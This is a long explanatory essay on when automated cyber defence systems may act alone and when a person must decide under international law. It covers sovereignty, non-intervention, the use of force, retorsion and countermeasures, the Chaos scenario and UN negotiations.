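# When automated cyber defence may act alone and when a person must decide under international law

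## Automated cyber defence and the legal question it raises

Automated cyber defence is software that detects hostile activity on a computer network and responds without a person approving each action. Suppose a government ministry runs such a system, and it detects an intruder copying files to a rented server in another country. The system can cut the connection and isolate the infected machine. If the ministry has set it up to do so, it can also send commands that shut down the foreign server. Either response finishes within about a second, and the analyst on duty opens the alert some minutes later.

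Cutting the connection affects only the ministry's own network, but shutting down the server affects a machine in another state. The server probably belongs to a hosting company that knows nothing of the intrusion, and other customers may depend on it, such as a clinic that uses it for bookings. International law, the treaties and customary rules that bind states in their dealings with each other, allows a state to take the first measure but may forbid the second. A government that wants to defend itself at machine speed must therefore decide in advance which responses the system may make alone and which must wait for a person.

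In their essay collection *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) give speed as one of the main reasons for wanting such capabilities. One contributor, the legal researcher Tim McFarland, notes that a cyber defence may have to respond within milliseconds. He describes the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each competing program searched for flaws in its rivals' software and attacked them while repairing flaws in its own, and the human teams could not intervene.

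That contest took place in a closed environment. In ordinary security work, the computer scientist Tanel Tammet wrote in the same volume in 2021, most of the reaction to attacks was still manual and slow, and the ambitious AI tools were not mature enough for wide use. Attackers' methods have advanced since then. When states met at the UN in July 2026, delegations including those of France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that automates the search for vulnerabilities and speeds up attacks. This account comes from *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

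### Control exercised in advance

McFarland argues that people still control an autonomous system, but they exercise that control before an operation instead of during it. A program carries out instructions that people wrote, however complicated those instructions are. For example, a program might follow the rule "if a machine on this network contacts an address on the blocklist, cut the connection". When it cuts a connection at three in the morning, it is carrying out a choice that someone made months earlier by writing the rule and drawing up the list.

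Haataja (2024) adopts this account in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre. He defines autonomy as a system's ability to operate in an environment in pursuit of its goal without direct or real-time human control. The definition applies whether the software follows fixed rules or uses machine learning. A system can have a good deal of autonomy in one function and none in another.

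Haataja cites a narrower definition from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent lacks autonomy if it relies on its designer's prior knowledge and does not learn for itself. That distinction may be useful in computer science, but it is a poor one for law, because a crude fixed rule that disables a foreign server does the same damage to the same state as a learned one. Tammet objects that the broad definition covers almost everything. McFarland associates autonomy with systems whose exact steps people cannot foresee, and Tammet points out that this is true of most non-trivial software, because it contains bugs and nobody knows what data it will receive. He is right, but the breadth does little harm here, because it includes simple systems, whose actions can also be unlawful.

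The idea of control in advance is harder to defend when software adjusts its own rules. Some systems derive their behaviour from example data and go on learning in use, so the rule in force may be one that no person wrote or even knows. McFarland replies that the operator intended the learning process, so its results still express the operator's intent. This is convincing on who is responsible, but weaker on whether anybody considered the case at hand. An official who switched on a learning system in March did not judge then whether a server that turned up in June was being operated for a foreign intelligence service, and some legal rules depend on that sort of judgement.

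The usual terms for how people and software divide the work refer to a "loop", the cycle from detecting an attack to responding to it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it, though someone may read a report afterwards.

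These terms describe single actions better than whole products. The ministry's system might block traffic unsupervised, isolate a minister's laptop under an analyst's supervision, and hold any command to a foreign server until a named officer approves it. McFarland gives the example of a cyber weapon that finds targets by itself but needs human approval before attacking them. A supplier's assurance that its product "keeps a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which actions it covers. A person on the loop who has only half a second to object is effectively out of the loop.

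### Inside the network and outside it

Passive defence means measures that work only inside the defended network, such as blocking traffic or isolating a machine. Active defence means measures taken outside it to block, trace or disrupt an attack. Hack-back is active defence that enters or disrupts the computers from which an attack appears to come. The ministry's command to the foreign server is an example of hack-back.

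Automated passive defence is old and common. Firewalls examine traffic at the edge of a network and allow or block it by preset criteria, mostly without users noticing. Some intrusion prevention systems also assess whether network activity is malicious, change the firewall's settings to block it, and remove infected files. In Haataja's view, international law does not prevent any of this. Legal problems arise when a measure causes effects in another state. Liivoja and Väljataga warn that labels such as "active" and "passive" have no formal legal significance. The labels are still useful because they indicate where an action takes effect, and much of the law depends on that.

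Liivoja and Väljataga think defence can raise harder legal questions than attack. An attacker generally builds a tool for one operation, so lawyers can study the circumstances and likely effects beforehand. A defender has to put the system in place before knowing who will attack, from where, or whether in peace or in war. If the system may also act in other people's networks, it has to identify the threat and its source and select a response, all under whichever body of law applies at the time. Haataja reaches much the same conclusion about automatic hack-backs, though his view is not entirely independent because he wrote a chapter of the 2021 volume.

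### When a response is a legal wrong

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations under international law.

The ministry's shutdown of the server easily satisfies the first part. A ministry is an organ of the state, so its conduct is the state's conduct. Acting through software doesn't change this, because such software is a tool that people use and, as Haataja puts it, has no separate existence in law. Attributing the intrusion is harder. To justify the shutdown as a response to a wrong by a foreign state, the ministry has to show that the intrusion was that state's act. It may be able to tell from its logs which machine sent the traffic. That is technical attribution, which means identifying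 the machines or people behind an operation. Legal attribution means establishing that the conduct counts in law as the act of a particular state, and a server's address is not enough to establish that, because criminals could have rented the server.

Haataja examines three obligations that a cyber operation with effects abroad can violate: the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, the ban on intervening in their affairs and the ban on using force. Whether the shutdown breaches each one generally depends on the nature and extent of its effects, and the thresholds are uncertain. Liivoja and Väljataga hold that an inadvertent breach of sovereignty is still a breach, so the ministry may gain little under the sovereignty rule by proving that it never meant to affect the clinic.

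A circumstance precluding wrongfulness is a recognised ground, such as consent, self-defence or necessity, for not treating a state's conduct as wrongful when it would otherwise breach an obligation. The obligation remains, and the state must comply with it again once the circumstance has passed.

The shutdown can thus be lawful either because it breached no obligation or because the state has an excuse for the breach. The difference matters for automation because it determines what the ministry needs to know. In the first case, the ministry needs to know what its command will do to the server. In the second, it also needs facts about the attack and the attacker, and each excuse has its own conditions.

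### What a person is needed for

General international law does not specify how much human control a cyber defence must have. No general rule requires a person to approve every hack-back, but the ordinary rules still apply when software carries one out. Whether a person must decide therefore depends on what each of those rules requires someone to judge.

Liivoja and Väljataga start from the premise that legal duties bind people, states and international organisations, never software. They therefore argue that the question is whether people can comply with the law while using a system, not whether the system itself can comply. An operator may leave a legally required assessment to the system if the system is able to make it. Otherwise, people must compensate by deciding beforehand, intervening at the time, or confining the system to surroundings where the problem does not arise. They will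 most likely need some combination of these.

The ministry can ordinarily block hostile traffic at its own network boundary without making a finding about any other state, so an official has no question of international law to decide before the block. But if the ministry intends to defend the server shutdown as a proportionate response to another state's wrongful act, someone must have judged that a state was behind the intrusion and that the harm done in response was not excessive. Officials can make part of this assessment in advance, for instance by forbidding the system to act against any server that carries other customers' services, but they cannot judge who ordered an intrusion until it has happened.

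Lawyers disagree about how much automation to allow largely because they disagree about how far such judgements can be made in advance or left to software. Liivoja and Väljataga lean towards allowing more. They write that a person who second-guessed the system at every step would defeat its purpose, and that even the duty to take precautions for civilians in armed conflict arguably does not demand constant human judgement. In the debate on autonomous weapons, however, the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. This concern is stronger for some rules than for others. Software can tell whether a file matches a known piece of malware, but deciding whether damage to a stranger's server is excessive takes judgement as well as measurement.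 If no person has considered that kind of case, the system's output does not supply the missing judgement.

### Two debates at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons and state conduct in cyberspace at the UN for years, but in separate forums. Since 2014, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have debated weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The debate on cyberspace began in a General Assembly committee in the late 1990s and continued in expert groups from 2004 and an open-ended working group from 2019. In both debates, governments agreed that existing international law applies to the subject, but they made little progress on software that acts alone.

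Liivoja and Väljataga document how little the debates on autonomous weapons and cyber operations overlapped. The weapons experts mentioned hacking as a danger that weapons need safeguards against, but avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. In the cyber working group, a chair's summary of December 2019 noted that autonomous features could make technology less predictable and so cause mistrust, but the group did not pursue the point. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace systems because its drafters had little time and did not want to complicate an already difficult subject. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017, an influential but non-binding expert statement of the law on cyber operations, acknowledges that worms and other programs can run by themselves, but does not examine the legal consequences.

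The neglect is odd, because malicious software was running unattended long before most of these meetings. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010, carried all its instructions because its makers could not count on an internet connection inside the plant.

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence tried to connect the two discussions in a 2019 working paper and the 2021 volume. The volume's editors concluded that autonomy complicates the legal assessment of cyber operations, but doubted that it requires entirely new rules. The contributors' opinions do not bind NATO. Three years after the volume appeared, Haataja wrote that the literature had only begun to develop.

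At the end of 2026, the two tracks are still separate. The weapons treaty's Seventh Review Conference closed in Geneva on 21 November. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether that instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that the conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate".

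It is unclear whether the instrument will cover software that disables a server. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes the weapons at issue as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data. That description fits a drone better than a program that reads network logs, and most hack-backs would not be lethal.

On the cyber side, the General Assembly decided in late 2025 to replace the working group with the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a permanent, state-led forum. Its first substantive session, in July 2026, discussed AI, but largely as a threat. UNIDIR's summary of the session, which was prepared with AI tools and which the institute warns may contain errors, also records a request that the forum avoid duplicating other UN talks on AI governance. If delegations honour that request, automated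 defence could again be left out of both debates.

The forum has some openings to discuss automated defence. Il Giornale's *Dalle regole all'azione*, an Italian report on the session, describes the discussion of international law as moving from general affirmations to concrete scenarios, such as attacks on hospitals and water networks. A defender's automatic response would fit naturally into such a scenario. The forum's thematic groups were due to meet in December 2026, including one on emerging threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure.

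Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* reports that Russia and a number of other states want any new cyber rules to be binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want them to be voluntary. Russia thus favours binding rules in the cyber forum but opposes them in the weapons forum, while the United States resists them in both. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 UNIDIR's director announced another forum, on AI in international security, which is to draw up a lexicon because different groups use terms such as "autonomy" very differently.

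Few governments had published a specific policy on autonomous cyber systems when Haataja surveyed the field in 2024, but those already running automated defences cannot wait for these talks to finish. Their lawyers and engineers have to decide beforehand, for each defensive action the system can take, whether the software may act alone, under supervision, or only after approval. For each action, they need to know which legal rule it might break, what harm a delay would cause, and how often the system is likely to act against the wrong machine. They can then record the decision in a standing authorisation, a written rule that a named authority approves in advance and that lets the system act when stated conditions are met.

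## Sorting defensive actions by where they take effect

Before the ministry's lawyers can decide what the system may do alone, they need a list of its possible actions and the territory in which each one takes effect. An action takes effect where the affected machine stands, even if the command came from the ministry's own control room. Eight actions are common:

| Action | What the system does | Where it takes effect |
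|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses traffic to or from an address | The defended network |
| Isolate a host | Cuts one machine off from the others | The defended network, or another state if the ministry rents the machine there |
| Patch | Repairs a flaw in a program | Wherever the repaired machine stands, normally the defended network |
| Redirect traffic | Sends traffic meant for a hostile address to a server the defender controls | The defended network, or other networks too if the ministry changes a public address directory |
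| Plant decoys | Sets out false files or machines to mislead an intruder | The defended network, unless a stolen decoy runs code on the thief's computer |
| Trace | Follows an attack back towards its source | The defended network if the system reads only its own logs, other states if it enters machines there |
| Remove malware remotely | Deletes hostile software over a connection | Wherever the infected machine stands |
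| Disable a server | Stops a machine that the attacker is using | The server's location, and anywhere else that depends on it |

A single name can cover actions with very different effects. The system can trace the intruder by reading the ministry's logs, which changes nothing abroad, or by breaking into the rented server and reading the files there, which means acting in another state. A rule that permits "tracing" would permit both, so the list needs a separate entry for each.

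The target also affects the classification. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, counts an operation as defensive only if it strikes the equipment the attacker is using. If the ministry answered the theft by disabling some other foreign computer, he would call the operation offensive, whatever its motive.

### Actions inside the state's own networks

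Haataja gives two reasons why a state may automatically block hostile foreign traffic: the block has no effects in another state's territory, and the state is exercising sovereign power over its own equipment. That power covers private computers as well as the government's. The NATO cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, explains in its online legal toolkit that a state has authority over all cyber infrastructure in its territory, subject to its international obligations. A government may therefore let software isolate a power company's infected machine without wronging any other state, provided its own law allows it.

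Some of a state's equipment operates far from home. In 2019, a NATO research group proposed a software agent that would run on a military drone and destroy enemy malware there when jamming cut the drone off from its operators. Haataja considers it equally lawful for a state to protect its own drones and ships this way in another state's offshore zones. The agent would be acting on the state's own machine unless it followed the malware back to an enemy control station.

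Blocking can still have consequences abroad. If the ministry blocks a whole range of addresses to stop one intruder, a foreign company in that range may lose access to the ministry's website. A state ordinarily has no duty to other states to keep such a connection open, unless it has promised to by treaty. It is less certain whether a duty exists when the defended network carries other countries' traffic, because a block there can interrupt services unrelated to the ministry. France regards "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" by a foreign state as a breach of its sovereignty. Read literally, that covers an outage in Lyon caused by another state's block. Schmitt, who quotes the statement, notes that its precise limits remain to be determined.

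Cloud services blur the line between inside and outside. If the ministry keeps its payroll records in a foreign data centre, the system may have to isolate a machine there. The host state is unlikely to object if the system uses the controls that the provider gives every customer. But breaking through the provider's controls to reach the underlying physical computer may affect other customers, and the ministry's rental contract gives it no right to break through. Schmitt considers the reverse case, asking whether an attack on Estonian government data in a Luxembourg data centre violates Estonia's sovereignty, and finds no settled answer in law.

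A defensive measure can violate the rights of people on the network even if it wrongs no other state. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes the UN working group's discussions from 2021 to 2025, in which a broad group of states affirmed that human rights law applies in full to states' use of information technology, often singling out privacy and freedom of expression. A system that opens employees' messages to look for malware affects their privacy, and one that blocks a news site because its advertisements carried malware affects what people can read. Domestic law may also require a warrant or a statutory power before the government acts on a private computer. The ministry's lawyers have to settle these points even for actions that raise no question between states, but they can usually do so in advance because the same few kinds of case recur every day.

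### What an effect abroad can breach

The prohibition of force in the UN Charter has the highest threshold of the three relevant rules. Many states judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force by asking whether its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a conventional one. Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, put the generally accepted minimum at operations that directly cause death, injury or significant destruction. Switching off a rented server falls far below that minimum, but damaging a server that controls a chemical plant's cooling might reach it.

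States have not agreed on a written threshold for when a cyber operation amounts to force. In the last round of the working group, Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Finland asked for specific language on this, Gronke and Steinbrecher report. Russia and Israel were among the states that resisted, and the agreed text on force changed little after the first annual report.

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. Lawyers disagree about what counts as coercion. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts required an act designed to force a state to behave in a way it would not choose. A minority thought an act was coercive if it deprived the state of control over the matter. On either view, altering the vote count in a foreign election is coercive, while criticism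 or propaganda is not.

Active defence will rarely break this rule. As Schmitt explains, international law governs a state's attack on computers abroad, so the attack is not one of the matters left to that state's free choice. A defender who stops the attack therefore takes away no decision that the attacker was entitled to make. The ministry's shutdown of the server would be intervention only if the ministry had a further aim, such as forcing the host state to change its trade policy.

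That leaves sovereignty as the rule a hack-back is most likely to break. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, point out that operations seldom reach the thresholds for force or intervention, so sovereignty is the only rule that the great majority of hostile state operations might break. The same reasoning applies to defensive operations, since most of them do even less damage.

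Schmitt describes two ways an operation can violate sovereignty. The first is by causing a sufficiently serious effect on another state's territory, whether on government or private equipment. Physical damage certainly qualifies if it is more than trivial. When he wrote in 2020, the prevailing view was that permanent loss of function also qualifies, as does harm that forces the owner to replace parts. He cites the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace their hard drives. He found no consensus on whether less serious effects qualify.

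The other way to breach sovereignty is to interfere with something that only governments may do, such as collecting taxes, holding elections or enforcing the law, or to do it in their place. This can be a breach even if it causes no damage. If the rented server holds a town's electoral roll as well as the clinic's bookings, shutting it down for ten minutes on polling day could breach sovereignty even if it restarts undamaged. The defending system would have little chance of detecting the government's use of the server, because a server's address does not show who is using it and governments often contract their work out to private firms.

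### How states read sovereignty

The United Kingdom's attorney general said in 2018 that sovereignty is a fundamental principle, but that no specific rule against violating it applies to cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, the ministry's shutdown of a server in Britain would be unlawful only if it amounted to a use of force or an intervention. When NATO adopted a doctrine in 2020 that treats sovereignty as a rule, Britain entered a reservation on that point. A US Defense Department memorandum of 2017 took a similar position to Britain's, but according to Haataja the United States has since departed from it.

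France and Iran are at the other extreme. CCDCOE quotes the French test as "any unauthorised penetration by a State" of the victim's systems, and contrasts it with the test that Germany and the Netherlands endorse. Haataja reads Iran's position the same way. On this view, the ministry breaches sovereignty as soon as its software enters the server, before it switches anything off. Schmitt suspected that other states would hesitate to adopt such a broad test because it would restrict their own operations.

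New Zealand accepts that sovereignty is a rule but holds that an intrusion, or even an operation with effects abroad, does not always break it. It updated its position shortly before the UN working group's final session in July 2025. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand added that the rule does not prohibit necessary measures, "with minimally destructive effects", to defend against malicious cyber actors. Of the positions described here that accept the rule, this one is the most permissive of hack-back, but its two conditions are demanding. Shutting down a server that a clinic depends on may not be minimally destructive, and it isn't necessary if blocking the server's address would have stopped the theft.

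Thailand and South Korea published positions at about the same time. According to CADE's summary, Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full to state activities in cyberspace, and that an operation can be internationally wrongful without amounting to force. South Korea described its view of sovereignty as close to Thailand's. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China submitted a position paper to the new UN forum in July 2026, adding respect for "digital sovereignty" to its older principle of cyber sovereignty. The added term gives little reason to expect China to tolerate more foreign activity on its networks.

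The UN talks did not settle whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. Gronke and Steinbrecher list a dozen states that said it is, including Austria, Japan, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa. Israel and others cautioned against using the working group's reports to resolve the debate. The final report of 2025 did record broad agreement that operations short of force may still be contrary to "other principles" of international law, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. Governments can accept that wording and still disagree about which operations it covers.

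These differences matter in ordinary cases, such as when the ministry's system switches the server off for an hour and leaves no damage. If the server is in Britain, the British government has no complaint about sovereignty under its own doctrine. If it is in France, the French government will regard the entry alone as a breach of sovereignty. In New Zealand, the answer depends on whether the measure was necessary and how much it disrupted. In a state that looks for permanent loss of function, the outage is probably too slight to be a breach, but few governments have said precisely what threshold they apply.

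None of these statements binds the other states, so Britain's reading does not protect the ministry in a dispute with France. An automated system also has to act before anyone knows which state will object. The ministry could set it to respond differently by country, using a table of national positions, but attackers can move between rented servers in minutes, and the published positions are too vague to turn into thresholds. It is safer to treat any unauthorised entry into a foreign machine as a possible breach. This may rule out some lawful responses, but when blocking is also available, an unlawful entry is worse than forgoing a lawful one.

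### Intent and unpredictable software

Liivoja and Väljataga hold that an inadvertent breach of sovereignty is still a breach, and Haataja argues that the same is true of an inadvertent use of force. He starts from the International Law Commission's position that only the state's act counts unless a rule requires a particular state of mind. Neither the prohibition of force nor the rule on sovereignty contains a general requirement of intent. Non-intervention does, because a state cannot coerce another without a purpose. The relevant purpose is the state's purpose in using the software, whether or not it foresaw each technical step.

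Stuxnet, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, shows how the rules on force, intervention and sovereignty can differ in their results. It also spread to computers in countries its makers had not meant to target, but did no harm there because they had programmed it to act only on the equipment configuration they knew Natanz used. Haataja considers what would have followed if it had destroyed machinery in those countries too. It would have been a use of force against them, even though accidental, but not intervention, since nobody was trying to coerce them. The spread alone would have breached sovereignty on the French and Iranian view but not on New Zealand's.

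He then imagines a version of Stuxnet that learns. Its makers give it the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and leave it to work out how. If it caused the same damage, the legal result would be the same. But the likelihood of unintended damage changes, because the makers can no longer predict what the program will do on an unfamiliar machine.

Schmitt agrees that a violation of sovereignty requires no intent. One example is software that a state sends only to map a foreign network but that unexpectedly damages the system. He also describes a response against state B that spills over into state C and permanently disables equipment there. In his view, C can complain even if the defender reasonably believed that nothing would spill over, because otherwise C would bear the loss with no right to reparation. He adds that the less control a state keeps over an operation, the more logical it is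 for that state to bear the risk.

States have not agreed on whether a cyber effect must be intended to violate sovereignty. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) summarises confidential discussions between members and partners of the NATO centre. In February 2022, participants compared an unintended cyber effect with an aircraft that strays into foreign airspace by mistake, but they reached no consensus. Haataja and Schmitt are less doubtful, but their views are not fully independent, because both draw on the Tallinn Manual, which Schmitt edited. Schmitt's argument about who should bear the loss is still good, and it is strongest when a state has chosen to release software it cannot fully predict.

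If the ministry cannot predict what a tool will do on an unfamiliar machine, it cannot know whether using the tool abroad will be lawful. Software that learns is less of a problem inside the ministry's own network, where a mistaken block usually harms only the ministry and its users. The worst cases are an unpredictable tool that is permitted to leave the network and a repair program that can copy itself onto outside machines.

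### The "Chaos" scenario

Haataja applies these rules to an imaginary AI system called Chaos, which he models on Mayhem, the program that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. State A uses Chaos to protect its government networks and critical infrastructure. When state B attacks, Chaos responds without a person approving any step. It first tries to block the traffic. If that fails, it can trace the attack, disrupt the computers behind it and, in the worst case, damage them physically.

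While Chaos only detects and blocks, state A is on safe ground, whether the attacker is an army, a gang or a bored teenager.

It is less certain that Chaos acts lawfully once it enters computers in state B to find out who is responsible. Haataja writes that few states would currently call this a violation of sovereignty if Chaos merely collects intelligence, because international law does not generally prohibit espionage. France and Iran seem to be exceptions, since both object to unauthorised entry as such. Participants in the Tallinn workshop added that the method of spying can be wrongful even if the spying is not, for example when an intruder damages a system while hiding evidence of the intrusion. An automated tracer could cause such damage by deleting logs to hide its entry.

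Whether a trace is lawful may also depend on who runs it and why. Schmitt maintains that a state usurps a governmental function if its police software enters foreign computers to gather evidence without the other state's consent. The workshop participants thought the law on remote searches was still unsettled. On Schmitt's view, however, the same technical step could be lawful for an intelligence service and unlawful for a police force. If Chaos automatically passes its findings to both, state A will find it hard to say whether it has carried out an intelligence operation or a police one.

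If Chaos also disrupts the attacking computers or causes limited physical effects, Haataja thinks a violation of sovereignty becomes more likely. Britain would disagree, and New Zealand might accept the measure if it was necessary and did very little damage. Much depends on who uses the machine and what is done to it. Ending one hostile process on a server that only the attackers use is less serious than stopping the whole server. Erasing the software the server needs to start is more serious than either, because the owner may then have to replace parts.

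If Chaos causes significant physical damage in state B, the operation is probably also an unlawful use of force, even if state A meant only to interrupt a connection and the program did something its designers had not foreseen. But whether the operation breaks the rule of non-intervention depends, at every stage, on state A's purpose in designing and using the system. If state A wants only to stop the attack, it does not break that rule, however much damage Chaos does.

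State A therefore needs no legal excuse for a block, may need one for a trace, and should expect to need one for disruption.

The scenario is also easier for the defender than real attacks tend to be, because the computers behind the attack are in the attacking state. State B could just as easily have rented computers in state C. Chaos would then disrupt machines in a country that took no part in the attack, and state A would have to justify the disruption to C.

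### Two remote clean-ups

Location matters even when the defensive action is deleting malware from a stranger's computer, which seems harmless compared with disabling a server because the owner normally benefits. Two police operations show why. In 2019 the French gendarmerie took control of a server in France that controlled Retadup, a worm that had infected computers in many countries. When infected machines contacted the server for instructions, the gendarmes' replacement server sent a command that made the worm delete itself. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a program used for spying, by triggering the malware's own delete function. The FBI had court warrants and confined the operation to computers in the United States.

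In both cases people approved the campaign and software then dealt with the individual machines, which is the kind of advance control a standing authorisation would provide. The French operation, however, changed software on computers in other states. Where those states had not consented, Schmitt's account of police powers suggests that this breached their sovereignty even if it did no harm, because law enforcement on a state's territory is reserved to that state. France would also find it awkward to defend the operation under the doctrine its armed forces ministry published the same year, under which it would be unlawful for another government's police to clean computers in Marseille in this way.

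The French side has reasonable arguments. The infected machines made the first contact, so the gendarmes did not have to break into them, and the command removed something that no owner wanted. The operation would also fit well with New Zealand's later formula, which allows necessary measures with minimally destructive effects. These arguments are stronger for a tested command that does one simple thing than for a system that devises its own removal method on each machine. Even a simple deletion can go wrong, for example on a hospital computer that nobody has updated for ten years.

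The FBI avoided the sovereignty question by acting only on machines in the United States. That left mainly questions of American law, which a judge could answer beforehand. A ministry can build the same limit into its system, but the system then has to determine where each machine is. Network addresses give only an approximate location, and users can disguise them.

The Tallinn workshop discussed this difficulty for police searches of data whose location nobody knows. One participant saw no violation if the state can reach the data from within its own jurisdiction, but thought it should ask permission once it learns that the server is abroad. Another suggested that a state acting in good faith does not consciously violate sovereignty, but this helps little if a state can violate sovereignty without intending to. For remote removal, the ministry would do better to have the system leave a machine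 alone and alert an analyst whenever it cannot establish that the machine is in the country.

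## Responses across a border that stop short of force

If the ministry's system acts on a machine in another state, it may breach that state's sovereignty. If it does, and the response stops short of force, the ministry has two likely legal excuses. It can claim the response was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop or repair its own wrongful act. Or it can plead necessity, an exceptional excuse for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The ministry needs neither excuse if the response broke no obligation. Lawyers call such a response a retorsion if it is unfriendly.

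In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for the NATO cyber defence centre, Stroppa asks whether software acting alone can meet the conditions for retorsion, countermeasures and necessity. She concludes that states may cautiously automate retorsion, but that the other two will probably need some human involvement. Her latest sources date from 2023, so her statements about what software can do are some years old. Schmitt, whose article she often relies on, is more permissive. He thinks the existing rules are sound and calls the difficulties "dilemmas of fact, not law".

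Most of the conditions come from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but tribunals rely on them. In 2002, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body treated the proportionality rule as a recognised principle of customary law. The ruling is included in the chapter *Countermeasures*, in an edition that adds later case law to the Commission's commentary.

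The ministry has to work out who or what can check each condition. Officials can settle some before an attack, and software can measure others during one. A person has to decide the rest at the time.

### Retorsion

The Commission lists limits on diplomatic contacts, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples of retorsion. States have often responded to cyber operations in this way. Stroppa notes that the United States removed diplomats and adopted sanctions after the hacking of the Democratic Party in 2016, and that Albania broke off relations with Iran in 2022 after an attack on Albanian government systems.

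Governments are unlikely to leave such decisions to software, but software could carry out smaller retorsions. Stroppa's examples include sending a warning to foreign operatives, slowing down a hostile operation, and watching an intruder in a honeypot, a decoy system on the defender's own network. The Tallinn Manual's experts also count blocking communications from another state as retorsion.

A state may take a retorsion whether or not the act it is responding to was unlawful. It does not have to legally attribute that act to anyone, and the law sets no proportionality test or time limit. The system therefore does not have to establish anything about the attacker, which is why Stroppa thinks retorsion suits automation.

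The only condition is that the response must itself be lawful. Officials can check this in advance for each action the system can take by looking at where the action takes effect and what the state has promised by treaty. A lawyer can identify these treaty commitments once and write the limits into the system's rules, since software cannot detect them from network traffic.

A supposed retorsion can become a breach of international law while the system is carrying it out. Stroppa gives the example of a system that responds to an attack by breaking into the attacker's computers to read information. Like the trace in the Chaos scenario, this may count as lawful espionage, and therefore as retorsion, until the software damages something. She therefore recommends automating only retorsions that clearly carry no risk of a wrongful act.

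Stroppa's example of a safe response is doubtful. She suggests that a system could gain access to the adversary's network without using that access, and leave the government to decide what to do next. But France and Iran hold that unauthorised entry is itself a breach of sovereignty, and Stroppa herself cites the legal scholar Russell Buchan, who observes that states tend to regard cyber espionage as a violation. Gaining access also usually means exploiting a flaw on an unfamiliar machine, and the attempt may crash it.

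Retorsions that stay inside the defended network are safer to automate. The rule still has to name the technique, as it does for tracing, because the ministry could slow an attacker in two ways. It could delay its own server's replies, which affects only its own equipment, or flood the attacker's machine with traffic, which affects equipment outside its network.

### The conditions for a countermeasure

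A state may take a countermeasure only in response to an internationally wrongful act that injured it, so the copying of the ministry's files may not give the state that right. If a foreign intelligence service copied them, most states would probably regard this as espionage that did not breach international law, though France would treat the entry itself as a violation of sovereignty. States with a stricter view of sovereignty therefore have more occasions to take countermeasures.

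Suppose instead that the intruder is wiping the computers that control a regional power grid, and the ministry's system could stop this by shutting down a server in state B. If a state is behind it, destruction on that scale is a much clearer breach of international law. Stroppa lists sixteen states that have confirmed the law of countermeasures applies to cyber operations, although China has been more cautious.

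Officials can decide in advance which kinds of attack they regard as wrongful, and software can recognise the clear cases. Cases near the threshold of a breach, where governments disagree, are harder. The test for wrongfulness is objective, and the International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it misjudges whether there was a wrong.

Legal attribution is more difficult. Wiping the grid's computers is a wrongful act of state B only if B's own organs did it, or if B is responsible for the people who did, for example because they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Stroppa argues that software can help with technical attribution but cannot establish this link, because the evidence may lie outside any network and attackers can plant false traces. An informant's report that a ministry in B paid the hackers could be decisive,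 but the system defending the grid will not have access to it. Schmitt also requires relatively high certainty about which state is responsible if software is to decide on the launch.

Schmitt notes that when criminals attack from state B without its backing, the injured state may still take countermeasures against B if B has failed in its own duty to stop harmful operations from its territory. But somebody must establish what B's government knew and what it could have done, which is no easier for software to detect than whether that government ordered the attack.

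Automation is more plausible when officials have already made the attribution. After months of investigation, they may have concluded that B is running a continuing campaign against the grid and identified the servers it uses. The system then only has to recognise the next attack as part of that campaign. It can still be wrong, because another group may copy B's tools or take over a server that B has abandoned.

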